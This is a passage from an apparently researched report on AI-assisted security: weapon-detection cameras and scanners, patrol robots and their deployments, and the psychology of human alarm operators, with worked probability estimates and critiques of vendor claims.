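Nine months later the same product made the opposite mistake. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was waiting outside with three friends after football practice and eating a bag of Doritos. The software flagged him as holding a gun, with 90% confidence according to the students' later lawsuit. Police arrived with guns drawn, made the four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. The police found no weapon.

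People had reviewed the picture twice by then, and the second review got it right. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), and the number of recipients from the state's inspector general for education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner reported:

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7.04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Approved the software's detection and sent an alert, which went to five school system staff and ten police staff |
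| 7.05 to 7.06 p.m. | Two senior school safety staff and a police officer who works with the schools | Saw no threat and cancelled the alert |
| 7.17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
| 7.23 p.m. | The first patrol officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

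Under the district's rules, only trained safety staff validate or cancel an alert, and nobody acts on an alert after it is canceled. Principals receive the messages for awareness only. But the principal could still open the original alert, and on a phone the enlarged image could push the cancellation message out of sight. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to police. The lawsuit alleges that she failed to acknowledge the notice and sent the resource officer a screenshot of the student. The students' lawyer says she overrode the cancellation.

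The precinct then handled what appeared to be a new report, with nothing to show that three officials had already dismissed it. WMAR-2 News reports that, according to the inspector general, schools cannot manage an alert once police are involved, so the district had also lost control of the matter. According to the lawsuit, the officers who responded had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

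In the chain described earlier, assessment worked within two minutes but communication failed. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that it train school leaders and police twice a year. Investigators could not confirm the district's account of its original training because the district produced no attendance records. The recommended changes still rely on a busy person noticing a message. Disabling the original picture when someone cancels an alert would remove that reliance.

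Omnilert and the superintendent at the time both said the system had worked as intended, by flagging a possible threat for people to check. That fairly describes what the software did. But Omnilert also sells the human review, and its reviewers forwarded the image, so the alert reached the principal with a trained person's approval.

The inspector general found that the student's hand movement and the position and angle of what he held set off the alert, not the bag alone. The report also found no sign of bias, on the grounds that the software looks at objects and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather disputes this. Software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about Black students than about others, so the finding does not settle whether this detector does.

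Sources also disagree about how often such alerts are wrong. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says that 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. Matthews explains that the inspector general's findings were narrower. Omnilert's monitoring stage filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded needed a call to police. Some of the rest involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Together, these figures mean that fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of the software's detections needed a call to police (0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004).

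The students' lawyer puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. If he is counting alerts that reached the schools, the software must flag about 300 objects a day before review. That is roughly one flag a month for each of the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, about as often as a good fence sensor raises a nuisance alarm. After review, each camera produces about one alert every two years.

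This is the best independent evidence that an AI video system can keep its nuisance alarms manageable, though human reviewers deserve most of the credit. It doesn't measure misses, since nobody counts the guns that the software overlooks. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) credits an AI detection system in one school district with identifying six real firearms. That is a real benefit, but nobody can calculate a detection probability from it without knowing how many guns passed the cameras unnoticed.

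### Scanners at the door

Many schools also screen people at the entrance. Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields instead of a camera to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry. The software still has to separate weapons from other things, and setting its threshold involves the same trade-off.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of making unsupported claims about its weapons scanners. According to the FTC, the company had said the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and someone then used it to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%.

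In a separate statement, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson summarised the allegation that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that at settings that did better, the false positive rate rose as high as 50%, which removed much of their advantage over ordinary metal detectors. According to another passage of the complaint, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the scanners detect only metallic objects.

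Evolv agreed to a settlement that bars it from misrepresenting its accuracy, speed, testing or effect on staffing, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. The company said that the case concerned past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. The second claim seems inconsistent with the allegation about average settings, but because the case was settled, no court has tested either side's evidence.

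In Baltimore City, a separate district from Baltimore County, scanners in 27 high schools process 14,000 entries each morning and about 30% trigger alerts, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a morning, or 155 per school. Nearly all are nuisance alarms set off by laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. District officials take this as a sign that the scanners deter students from bringing weapons, but the results would be the same if few students had ever brought weapons or if the scanners had missed them.

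Other districts report better results. Scanners in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops, NBC Chicago reports. The Granite School District in Utah calls its scanners an "effective deterrent" and says fewer weapons have come onto its campuses since it installed them, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. This is a correlation, with no comparison to similar schools without scanners. Granite pays $280,000 to lease the scanners for four years. The staff who run them cost $250,000 a year, or $1 million over the lease, more than three times the price of the equipment.

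### When someone tries to fool the detector

The failures described so far were accidental, but intruders may also try to make a detector fail. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, found that a specially computed printed pattern could sharply reduce a detector's ability to find the person carrying it. They could examine the detector while designing the pattern, which most intruders would not be able to do.

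*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes an exercise in which engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a detector on US Marines as they walked around. Eight Marines then tried to approach it unseen, and all eight succeeded by moving or covering themselves in ways that the training pictures had not included. Scharre's account relies on the recollection of an official who was involved, so it is an anecdote and not a measured result, but the explanation fits the results of tests on unfamiliar pictures.

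A detection probability from ordinary tests is a poor guide to how a detector will perform against someone who has found a reliable way to fool it. That person gets past it every time, and can do the same at every site that uses the same software. Testers therefore need to include people who are free to try any way of fooling the detector, as well as people who walk across the camera's view as instructed.

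How a site combines its sensors also matters more against an intruder who tries to fool the camera software. If the alarm requires both the camera software and the fence sensor to detect something (an AND rule), fooling the software is enough to prevent an alarm. If either can trigger the alarm (an OR rule), the intruder has to defeat both, and a pattern or disguise designed for a camera does not affect a cable that senses movement in the fence.

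## Patrol robots and what their deployments have delivered

A camera on a wall records only what happens in front of it, which was the problem in the cafeteria at Antioch High School. A patrol robot carries its cameras around the site, so one machine can check a large area. But it can be in only one place at a time, and it has to navigate on its own.

### How a patrol robot works

A robot needs a map before it can patrol. An operator usually drives it around the site while a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, records the positions of walls, pillars and other fixed objects. New York City set aside two weeks for a robot to map the Times Square subway station, according to a *Transcript* (2023) from the Mayor's Office. Once the map is made, staff mark where the robot may drive and which places it should visit. In a Carnegie Mellon University project, an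 officer can edit the list of places, and the software plans a route between them within permitted lanes, according to the project's *System Summary*.

A patrolling robot has to track its position on the map, which engineers call localisation. Counting wheel turns gives an estimate, but small errors add up, and an error of 1% would put the robot 24 metres out after a 2.4-kilometre loop. The software therefore keeps comparing the lidar's latest measurements with the map and moves its estimate to the best match. This works well among bare walls and pillars. It is harder in an open plaza with few fixed objects, or in a car park where parked vehicles hide the walls and change places every day.

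A patrol robot relies on live sensor readings to avoid people and cars, because they are not on its map. It slows, stops or steers around whatever is in its way. But a child can run into its path faster than it can react, and a sensor designed to detect raised objects may miss a drop, such as a flight of steps or the edge of a pool.

Intruders are also harder to detect from a moving camera. Software on a fixed camera can pick out movement by comparing each frame with an earlier one, since the background stays still. When the camera moves, everything in the picture changes, so the robot depends more on recognising particular objects. The Carnegie Mellon system checks about once a minute for people who are lying down, loitering or trespassing, and marks their location on an officer's screen. Knightscope's K5, the model in most of the cases below, can detect unusual heat, according to KSAT's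 *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound 'autonomous security robot'* (2024). *What the Watchbot Sees* adds that the K5 can compare images with police databases of wanted people and record signals from nearby wireless devices.

Patrol robots rely on remote staff to handle what their software cannot. In Salem, Oregon, robots made by the Oregon company Daxbot streamed video to the company's command team, who watched live whenever a robot detected someone, according to the Salem Reporter. The team then decided whether to call the city's security contractor or the police. San Antonio's airport planned for its robot to show a person's badge to the command centre, where an employee would decide whether to let the person through the door.

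The robot must also stop to recharge. A K5 in Dublin, Ohio, worked 12-hour shifts and then returned to a charging dock, according to Dexerto's *AI-powered "robo cops" are now patrolling Ohio*.

### How much of a site one robot covers

A robot on a loop of T minutes passes each point once every T minutes. Suppose something happens at one of those points, starts at a random moment and lasts d minutes, where d is shorter than the loop. The chance that the robot passes while it is going on is

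P(robot passes) = (d / T) × uptime

where uptime is the share of the time that the robot is actually patrolling. With a 30-minute loop, a five-minute break-in and 85% uptime, the chance is (5 / 30) × 0.85, or about 14%. A robot that spends half of each day on its charger would pass only about 8% of such break-ins.

The robot can also see some distance ahead and behind. A K5 in a parking garage at Houston's main airport drove at 1 to 3 miles an hour, according to Houston Airports' *Customer Care and Safety Robot Now Welcoming Travelers at Bush Airport* (2021). At 3 miles an hour, a robot covers about 80 metres a minute. If its cameras can recognise a break-in from 40 metres in either direction, each point stays in view for about one extra minute per loop, and the chance rises to (6 / 30) × 0.85, or 17%.

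Seeing a break-in is useful only if someone can get there before it ends. Suppose guards need four minutes to respond, as in the Sandia example earlier. The robot then has to pass during the first minute of a five-minute break-in, and the chance of that is (1 / 30) × 0.85, or about 3%. The table compares the robot with a fixed camera that covers the spot and has the same 85% uptime, assuming that both recognise whatever is in view:

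| Length of the event | Robot passes during it | Robot passes with at least four minutes left | Fixed camera detects it with at least four minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14% | 3% | 85% |
| 15 minutes | 43% | 31% | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 85% | 74% | 85% |

Patrol robots are poorly suited to quick break-ins but much better suited to slow problems, such as a door left open, a machine overheating or someone sleeping in a stairwell.

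The comparison favours the camera because it assumes the camera is pointing at the right place. A 30-minute loop at 3 miles an hour is 2.4 kilometres long, and it would take 30 cameras that each see 80 metres to cover it. A site with only one of those cameras would detect about 3% of break-ins at random points on the loop, so one robot would detect more than one camera but far fewer than all 30.

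Salem put the cost of installing a recorded camera system in its garage at $187,000. Dublin paid $128,080 for two robots for a year, so one robot for three years at that rate would cost about the same as Salem's cameras. The comparison is rough because the two sites differ, and cameras also need maintenance and someone to watch them.

Six robots spaced evenly around the loop would pass each point every five minutes and meet 85% of five-minute break-ins, at six times the price. With a regular loop, a thief can wait for the robot to pass before breaking in. Randomised routes, which Daxbot says its robots follow, remove that advantage but do slightly worse against a thief who arrives at an arbitrary time. If visits come at random, averaging one every 30 minutes, the chance of at least one visit during a five-minute break-in is 1 − e^(−5/30), or about 15% before allowing for uptime, compared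 with about 17% for a regular loop.

### How many deployments have lasted

In 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Proof News counted security robot deployments since 2015 and published the results with 404 Media. By searching news articles and contacting the contract holders, its reporters found at least 21 deployments, of which at least 13 had ended. Most of the canceled deployments used Knightscope robots.

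The 62% ratio is probably not the failure rate of the whole industry, because the count covers only part of it. Knightscope alone had 23 customers and 52 machines in service in June 2020, according to company figures quoted by the trade publication IPVM. That is more customers than the number of deployments Proof News found in over a decade. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* reported that in 2024 the company delivered a robot to the tenth of 43 properties covered by an agreement with a single casino operator. Newspapers are more likely to cover a city council's robot than one in a warehouse, and they seldom report that a customer has renewed a lease, so the count is better evidence about public trials than about private ones. IPVM's figures do not suggest a boom in private business either, since Knightscope's customers fell from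 25 to 23 in the year to June 2020.

Robot contracts can end for reasons other than poor performance, such as public opposition, a trial's end date or a lack of money. The New York Police Department returned a leased Spot, the four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in 2021 after a public outcry over surveillance. According to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*, the department brought Spot back two years later for use in places too dangerous for police or firefighters.

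### Two parking garages

Dublin's K5, which residents named DubBot, started work in the Rock Cress Parking Garage on 25 July 2025. The city ended the trial on 12 May 2026. The robot had identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests, according to *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026). A city spokeswoman said it "did not fully meet our operational needs".

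Dublin originally planned to run two robots for two years at a cost of $238,440. The second never patrolled, because the park chosen for it lacked the necessary infrastructure and Knightscope needed more time to build it, according to Guessing Headlights' *$67,548 Dublin Police Robot Sacked From Service*. The city paid $128,080 for the first year and expects $60,532 back, which would bring the cost of one robot for 291 days to $67,548, or about $232 a day. If DubBot worked one 12-hour shift a day, that is about $19 an hour, roughly the average wage of a private guard in the United States. Employing a guard costs more than the wage, but the robot was much less of a bargain than advertised.

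Finding no crime in ten months is weak evidence of how well the robot's cameras and software work. If thieves had broken into ten cars during the trial, taking five minutes each time, a robot with a 14% chance of passing each break-in would have missed all ten about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). There may also have been little crime to find, or the sight of the robot may have kept thieves away. The city installed gate arms and mirrors in the garage during the trial, so even a fall in crime would have been hard to attribute to the robot.

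The police department's fixed number-plate cameras have produced more results. The City of Dublin's *Public Safety Technology* page credits them with more than 130 documented investigative successes since the summer of 2024. This is the city's own count, and how much the cameras contributed to each case is unknown. Their task is easier, though, because cars drive past them on the main routes in and out of the city, and the software only has to compare each plate with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles.

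The effect of Salem's trial was even less certain when it ended. On 2 February 2026 the city put robots in the Pringle Parkade, a downtown garage, for a two-month test, according to the City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026). The city hoped to deter reckless driving, trespassing and partying, which speed bumps had not stopped. Two of the three robots patrolled at a time, from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m., for about a third of the cost of a human guard, according to Daxbot's summary of a Salem Reporter article, *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage* (2026).

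The trial ended in April, and a city spokesperson said there was no more funding for it. Afterwards a police sergeant told Proof News that complaints about the garage were "drastically down", but he could not say whether traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols had caused the drop. Because the drop he described came after the robots had left, it could equally be used to argue for removing them.

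### Accidents, vandals and escorts

Knightscope's best-known accident happened in July 2016, when one of its robots, weighing about 300 pounds, ran over a 16-month-old boy's foot at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The foot swelled but did not break. The boy's mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). Knightscope said the robot had veered to avoid the child, who ran backwards into it. That would explain the collision, but not why the robot kept moving afterwards, if the mother is right that it did.

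The next year a Knightscope robot fell into a fountain in Washington, DC. The company's chief executive, William Santana Li, told the New York Times that it was investigating, and the customer got a free replacement. But in a press release three days later the company joked about "unauthorized and unscheduled submarine trials" and did not say what had gone wrong, as IPVM complained in *Security Robots Are Just Entertainment 2017* (2017). Other customers could not tell from the release whether their own robots had the same fault.

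People also attack the robots. In 2017, police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man accused of knocking one over (Reisinger, 2017). The same year, a robot patrolling San Francisco's Mission District was smeared with barbecue sauce, covered with a tarpaulin and nearly toppled in its first month, according to *US Crime-fighting robot gets rolled out of town*, an article republished by New Zealand's security industry association (NZSA). Unlike a guard, who can move away or call for help, a robot needs someone to protect it, which costs money.

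In September 2023 New York Mayor Eric Adams announced that a K5 patrol robot would begin a two-month trial in the Times Square subway station. It would patrol from midnight to 6 a.m., keeping off the platforms, and would record video and carry a button that connected passengers to a live person. Adams stressed that the robot cost $9 an hour, less than the minimum wage, and took "no bathroom breaks, no meal breaks". A police officer would accompany it during the trial, mainly to answer questions from the public, and after that it would patrol alone.

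Two officers had to stay with the robot throughout, according to Sommerfeldt, in *NYPD 'robocop' no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*. They were there either to recharge it or to protect it, and it could not use the stairs, according to The Star's *This robot helper failed to win over the NYPD* (2024). At the department's starting wage of $27 an hour, each hour of patrol by two officers cost at least $63 with the robot and $54 without it.

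The trial ended in early December, and the K5 spent the next two months in a storage room at the station while the city was still paying for a six-month contract. The lease was cheap, at about $12,250 for seven months by the city's first estimate. City Hall did not explain why the robot never returned to patrol, and the police department said only that the pilot was complete.

A West Side Spirit column, *Robot Cop in Times Square, a Fiasco from the Start*, describes two officers following the robot while playing on their phones. On another occasion, during a protest above ground, the columnist found a dozen officers guarding the robot while it was switched off. The column is openly hostile to the project, and one visit may not be typical, but the column is not the only evidence for the two-officer escort.

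### Arriving too late, and arriving with nothing to do

The same columnist saw the robot respond to an emergency exit alarm, but whoever had opened the door was gone by the time it arrived. Its speed explains much of this. At three miles an hour, which is walking pace, a K5 cannot catch up with someone who walks away, and it takes two and a half minutes to reach an alarm 200 metres away.

San Antonio's airport wanted a K5 robot to help it respond to door alarms. Staff set off alarms in secure areas every day, mostly by accident, and federal rules require the airport to respond to each one. The airport planned to station the robot near the doors with the most alarms, in an area closed to the public, so that it could go to a door and show the command centre who was there. On paper this was a sensible use of a robot, because nearly all the alarms were harmless, it would work indoors on flat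 floors, a person would make the decisions, and staff would be free for more useful work.

The city council approved the lease in February 2024 by seven votes to three. The contract let the airport cancel after as little as 30 days, according to the San Antonio Report, and the airport used that option. A spokesperson told Proof News that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way around, and that it did not respond efficiently to door alarms. The system needed all of these to work, because an employee still has to walk to the door if the robot gets there but cannot send a readable picture of the badge. A fixed camera at each of the busiest doors would have shown the person from the moment the door opened, though staff could not have used it to ask for a badge unless it also had a speaker.

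Even a patrol robot that arrives in time can only watch, record and talk. In January 2025, a guard company brought three Daxbot robots to the IDEA Tempe business campus in Tempe, Arizona (Phoenix New Times, 2025). The robots told trespassers to leave but could not force them to. A visitor, Adam Pioth, filmed a man outwitting one of the robots after it ordered him off the premises, and the clip appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Pioth later noticed that the robots no longer told him he was trespassing, and only paused in front of him before slowly moving on. By March 2026 the robots were gone, and neither the campus nor Daxbot told Proof News why.

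### Whether robots reduce crime

Vendors say that a robot prevents crime by being seen. A thief who sees a flashing robot on patrol may leave without knowing how rarely it passes. If the vendors are right, a robot that never records an offence might still be preventing crime, and the coverage calculation above would miss most of its value.

Knightscope's brochure *It's All About the Results!* (2026) gives before-and-after figures for six customers. It claims that a police department in Los Angeles County went from 48 crime reports to 26, and that a parking structure in San Francisco went from about 20 crimes a month to two in a year. It also claims that a hospital network previously averaging two crimes a week in its car parks had none in the first year, and that a 640-unit housing complex in Las Vegas dropped off the list of addresses with the most emergency calls. The brochure does not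 identify who collected the numbers, which periods they cover or what else changed at each site.

Reporters have checked one of these examples. In 2021, a Las Vegas police spokesperson confirmed that the complex was no longer a top source of emergency calls but could not attribute the drop to the robot, according to NBC Bay Area. The landlord's spokesperson said there had been no dramatic changes since the robot arrived, though he thought it was a great tool for keeping a large community safe. *Security robots expand across U.S., with few tangible results*, an NBC News article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, includes his answer and the law professor Ryan Calo's comparison of the machines to a "roving scarecrow".

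The fall from 48 crime reports to 26 is too large to be ordinary random variation at a single site. But Knightscope chose which customers to feature, and among dozens of sites a few would show large falls even if the robots did nothing. Managers also tend to buy a robot after an unusually bad period, when crime would usually return to normal anyway. Daxbot's *Autonomous Security Robots for 24/7 Patrol* advertises a "90% success rate in deterring break-ins", which is even harder to interpret because nobody can calculate such a rate without knowing how many people would have broken in without the robot.

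A fair test would compare sites that have robots with similar sites that do not, over the same months, and it would have to be fairly large. Suppose a garage has ten incidents a year and a robot prevents 30% of them. Two garages with no real difference between them would often differ by four incidents, so a difference of three could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 150 incidents in the garages without robots, or roughly 15 garages with robots and 15 without, for a year. None of the cities described here reported a comparison site, and a trial in one garage could not have settled the question however long it ran.

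The evidence that robots record useful material is better, although it too comes mostly from sellers. An article published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes incidents involving customers of the guard company Allied Universal. In one, a robot's eye-level camera got much clearer video of the culprits than other cameras had, and police received the footage. In another, a robot's heat sensor picked up a hot spot at a shopping centre kiosk after closing time, and a guard found a curling iron left plugged in. Patrols have a good chance of catching slow events like an overheating appliance, and in this case a guard was available to respond.

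### Robots alongside guards

Some deployments have continued for years. The Star reported in 2024 that Knightscope robots had been patrolling parts of Los Angeles since 2022. Houston Methodist Hospital was using them until at least about 2024, according to *The decline and fall of the security robot* on the Houston blog Off the Kuff. A casino security chief told Security Magazine that he was pleased with his K5 and wanted more robots. These customers presumably think the machines are worth the fees, but renewing a lease shows only that the customer is satisfied, and none of these accounts includes a measured effect on crime. Casinos and hospitals also have smooth floors, without the stairs of a subway station, and guards on duty around the clock to act on what the robot finds.

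Buyers who want a movable camera can also use a surveillance trailer, a mast of cameras that they tow to a trouble spot and leave there. A trailer cannot patrol, but it does not need to navigate, and it watches its spot continuously. Surveillance trailers had a growing presence in 2024 at ISC West, the security industry's main American trade show, while drones and robots declined, according to IPVM's *The Failure of Security Robotics 1.0 Analyzed*.

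As part of its move into guarding, Knightscope bought Event Risk, a national guard company, in 2026. Li told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything, but that the combination could be powerful. Later that year, Knightscope executives told analysts that they wanted to expand this managed security business (Bosch, 2026, *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges*).

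Combining a patrol robot with an on-site guard helps to a limited extent. If the guard can reach a break-in within two minutes instead of four, the robot has three minutes of a five-minute break-in to raise a useful alarm, and its chance of doing so rises from about 3% to 8.5%. All of that improvement comes from the guard, and a shorter patrol loop or a few fixed cameras would add more. The customer also has to pay for both the robot and the guard, so most of the saving that made robots attractive disappears unless the robot lets one guard do the work of two.

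## The people who watch: missed signals, ignored alarms and misplaced trust

Sensors, video software and patrol robots pass their results to a person, who has to notice an alert, judge it and act on it. That person often works alone at night, watching for a break-in that may not happen all year. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, and their experiments help explain why a capable, motivated operator can still miss an intruder on the screen.

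### How attention falls during a watch

British radar operators hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review of this research for Sandia, describes the clock test he built. A black pointer moved around a blank dial in 0.3-inch steps, one a second, and volunteers pressed a key whenever they saw it take a double step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, double steps came 12 times in 20 minutes, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

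Observers' accuracy dropped by about 10% after the first half hour of a two-hour session and then declined more gradually, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many other tasks, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decrement. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance fully. Some volunteers did worse overall because they were waiting for a telephone call during the test, but they improved sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder. Others had a second display showing an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, where Mackworth had told them to expect more signals. This had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025),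 a review of 75 years of this research, reports that telling people how well they were doing also reduced the decrement.

Observers report a heavy mental workload on standard questionnaires, as Grier et al. (2003) note, although researchers long assumed that watching was undemanding and that people's attention drifted because they had too little to do. According to See, the best-supported explanation is that attention is a limited supply that watching uses up faster than the brain replaces it. This would explain why breaks help, though no theory yet explains all of the results.

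Most volunteers in these experiments were watching simple artificial displays, so the results might not apply to a control room. See describes three studies that came closer to real work. In one, 42 working CCTV operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond processing plants and looked for four kinds of behaviour, such as someone picking up a small object. About 23% lost concentration at some point in the first half hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third. In another, researchers inserted simulated aircraft into the live picture that North American air defence operators were monitoring. Performance did not decline over time on most shifts, but it did between midnight and 7 a.m. In the third, 30 ships' officers spent eight days in a realistic bridge simulator and reacted more slowly at the end of every four-hour watch than at the beginning.

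The decrement therefore does affect professionals, although the air defence result suggests it is not inevitable. The time of day also matters, because patrol robots and night cameras do much of their work in the hours when the air defence operators' performance declined. A sentry's shift is also much longer than most experiments. According to See, sentries commonly stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant.

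### Failing to see and declining to report

An operator may miss an intruder because they could not tell the intruder from the background, or because they suspected one but decided the suspicion was not worth reporting. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that every picture gives the observer an impression of some strength. Pictures with an intruder give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap because a crouching man and a bush can look alike. The observer reports an intruder whenever the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, which psychologists call the criterion. It works like the threshold on the gun detector described earlier.

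The distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, is the observer's sensitivity, written d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Researchers calculate it from the share of real signals the observer reports, called the hit rate, and the share of harmless events the observer wrongly reports, called the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. See reports an experiment in which people watching a display detected 40.5% of signals and wrongly reported 5.2% of other events. That gives −0.24 − (−1.63), or a d′ of about 1.4. People who listened for the signals instead scored about 1.8, and those who got both sound and picture scored 2.0, which is a good reason for an alarm console to make a noise as well as light up.

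The next table shows what happens to an imaginary operator when only one of the two quantities changes:

| Operator | Intruders reported | Harmless pictures reported |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2, cut-off halfway between the two averages | 84% | 16% |
| d′ of 2, stricter cut-off | 50% | 2.3% |
| d′ of 1, same stricter cut-off | 16% | 2.3% |

The operator in the second row sees exactly as well as the one in the first but has become more reluctant to report, so the site loses about 40% of its detections.

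Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether greater caution or falling sensitivity causes the vigilance decrement. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more cautious over time, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity itself fell. *The vigilance decrement* describes one attempt to reconcile these findings, in which caution explains the decline when events come slowly and loss of sensitivity matters more as they come faster. Recent work has challenged the claim about sensitivity. A simpler possibility is that observers also sometimes stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither intruders nor harmless movement, which looks in the statistics like a mixture of greater caution and weaker sensitivity.

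A supervisor's response should depend on why an operator missed a signal. An operator who is reluctant to raise an alarm might respond to feedback, or to a rule that doubtful pictures must go to a colleague. Neither would help an operator who is looking elsewhere.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a shift, before they are tired. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported this effect in an experiment modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

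*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed a much larger set of data, millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for banned items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were members of the public playing for fun, but with so many searches, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

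*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises research showing that when targets are rare, people report a smaller share of them and make fewer false alarms. This suggests that they adopt a stricter cut-off, and they also give up sooner on pictures that seem empty. Both habits are reasonable for someone trying to minimise mistakes. If one picture in 100 shows an intruder, the cut-off that minimises total errors for the operator with a d′ of 2 would catch only about 10% of intruders. Over 10,000 pictures, it would produce about 95 mistakes, 90 of them missed intruders. The halfway cut-off would miss only 16 intruders but would raise about 1,570 false alarms.

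A security manager wants a different cut-off, because missing an intruder is far worse than checking a harmless picture. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 needless checks, then with the best cut-off the same operator catches 98% of intruders but also has to report 56% of the harmless pictures. Few people would keep that up all night unless told to, and the colleagues checking the reports would soon complain.

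*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a test in which, unlike in some other experiments, rare targets caused no extra misses, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Some misses happen because observers respond too quickly. Observers catch some of these mistakes when they can correct their last answer, so a console with an undo button would probably recover a few detections.

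The misses that remain are hard to prevent. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, including having two people search together and making them respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but it also increased false alarms. Airports do something similar when they show screeners fake threats, which a later section examines.

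Real threats are far rarer among the alarms operators review than targets were in Wolfe's experiment. In Baltimore County, fewer than about one in 2,500 of the gun detector's flags needed a call to police, which is rarer than the rarest items in the phone game. The comparison is not exact, because the software shows the reviewer one picture with the suspicious object marked, which leaves less to search. But the pressure on the reviewer's cut-off for treating a flag as real is probably similar, since almost every previous flag was harmless.

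### Alarms that nobody believes

Sandia National Laboratories warns trainees that a high rate of nuisance alarms can lower the probability of detection through the "cry wolf" syndrome, in which people stop taking a working sensor seriously. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about this, *Cry Wolf*, in 1984. James Bliss and his colleagues later found that many people respond to alarms about as often as they expect the alarms to be real, a habit called probability matching.

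Probability matching would fail badly at a quiet site. In the earlier example of a perimeter with 100 zones and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, about one alarm in 38,000 was real. An operator who matched that rate would check roughly one alarm a year, and it would almost certainly be a nuisance alarm.

Checking every alarm is still worth the effort. At 15 seconds each, 36,500 alarms take about 150 hours a year, or less than four working weeks. A site with something valuable to protect should gladly spend that time to catch its one intruder. But the operator may find a rabbit every time, and could stop checking for years without any visible penalty. A manager who blames the operator for ignoring alarms overlooks how thoroughly working with the system has conditioned the operator to ignore them.

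People can tune out alarms even when a life depends on them. According to See, a heart patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died in 2010 after nursing staff tuned out alarms for 20 minutes while the patient's heart rate fell. A later section describes the best-known security case, in which a guard silenced an alarm at the Y-12 nuclear plant in 2012.

### When an aid is worse than none

A bad alarm system may be useless if people ignore it, but it can also do harm by drawing their attention away from what they would have noticed unaided. In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled the results of experiments on imperfect warning aids and estimated that people do better with no aid at all than with one that is right less than about 70% of the time.

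Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, to find out whether Conflict Probe, software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close, was accurate enough to show to more air traffic controllers. Across 12 studies they found a crossover at 65%, close to the earlier estimate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

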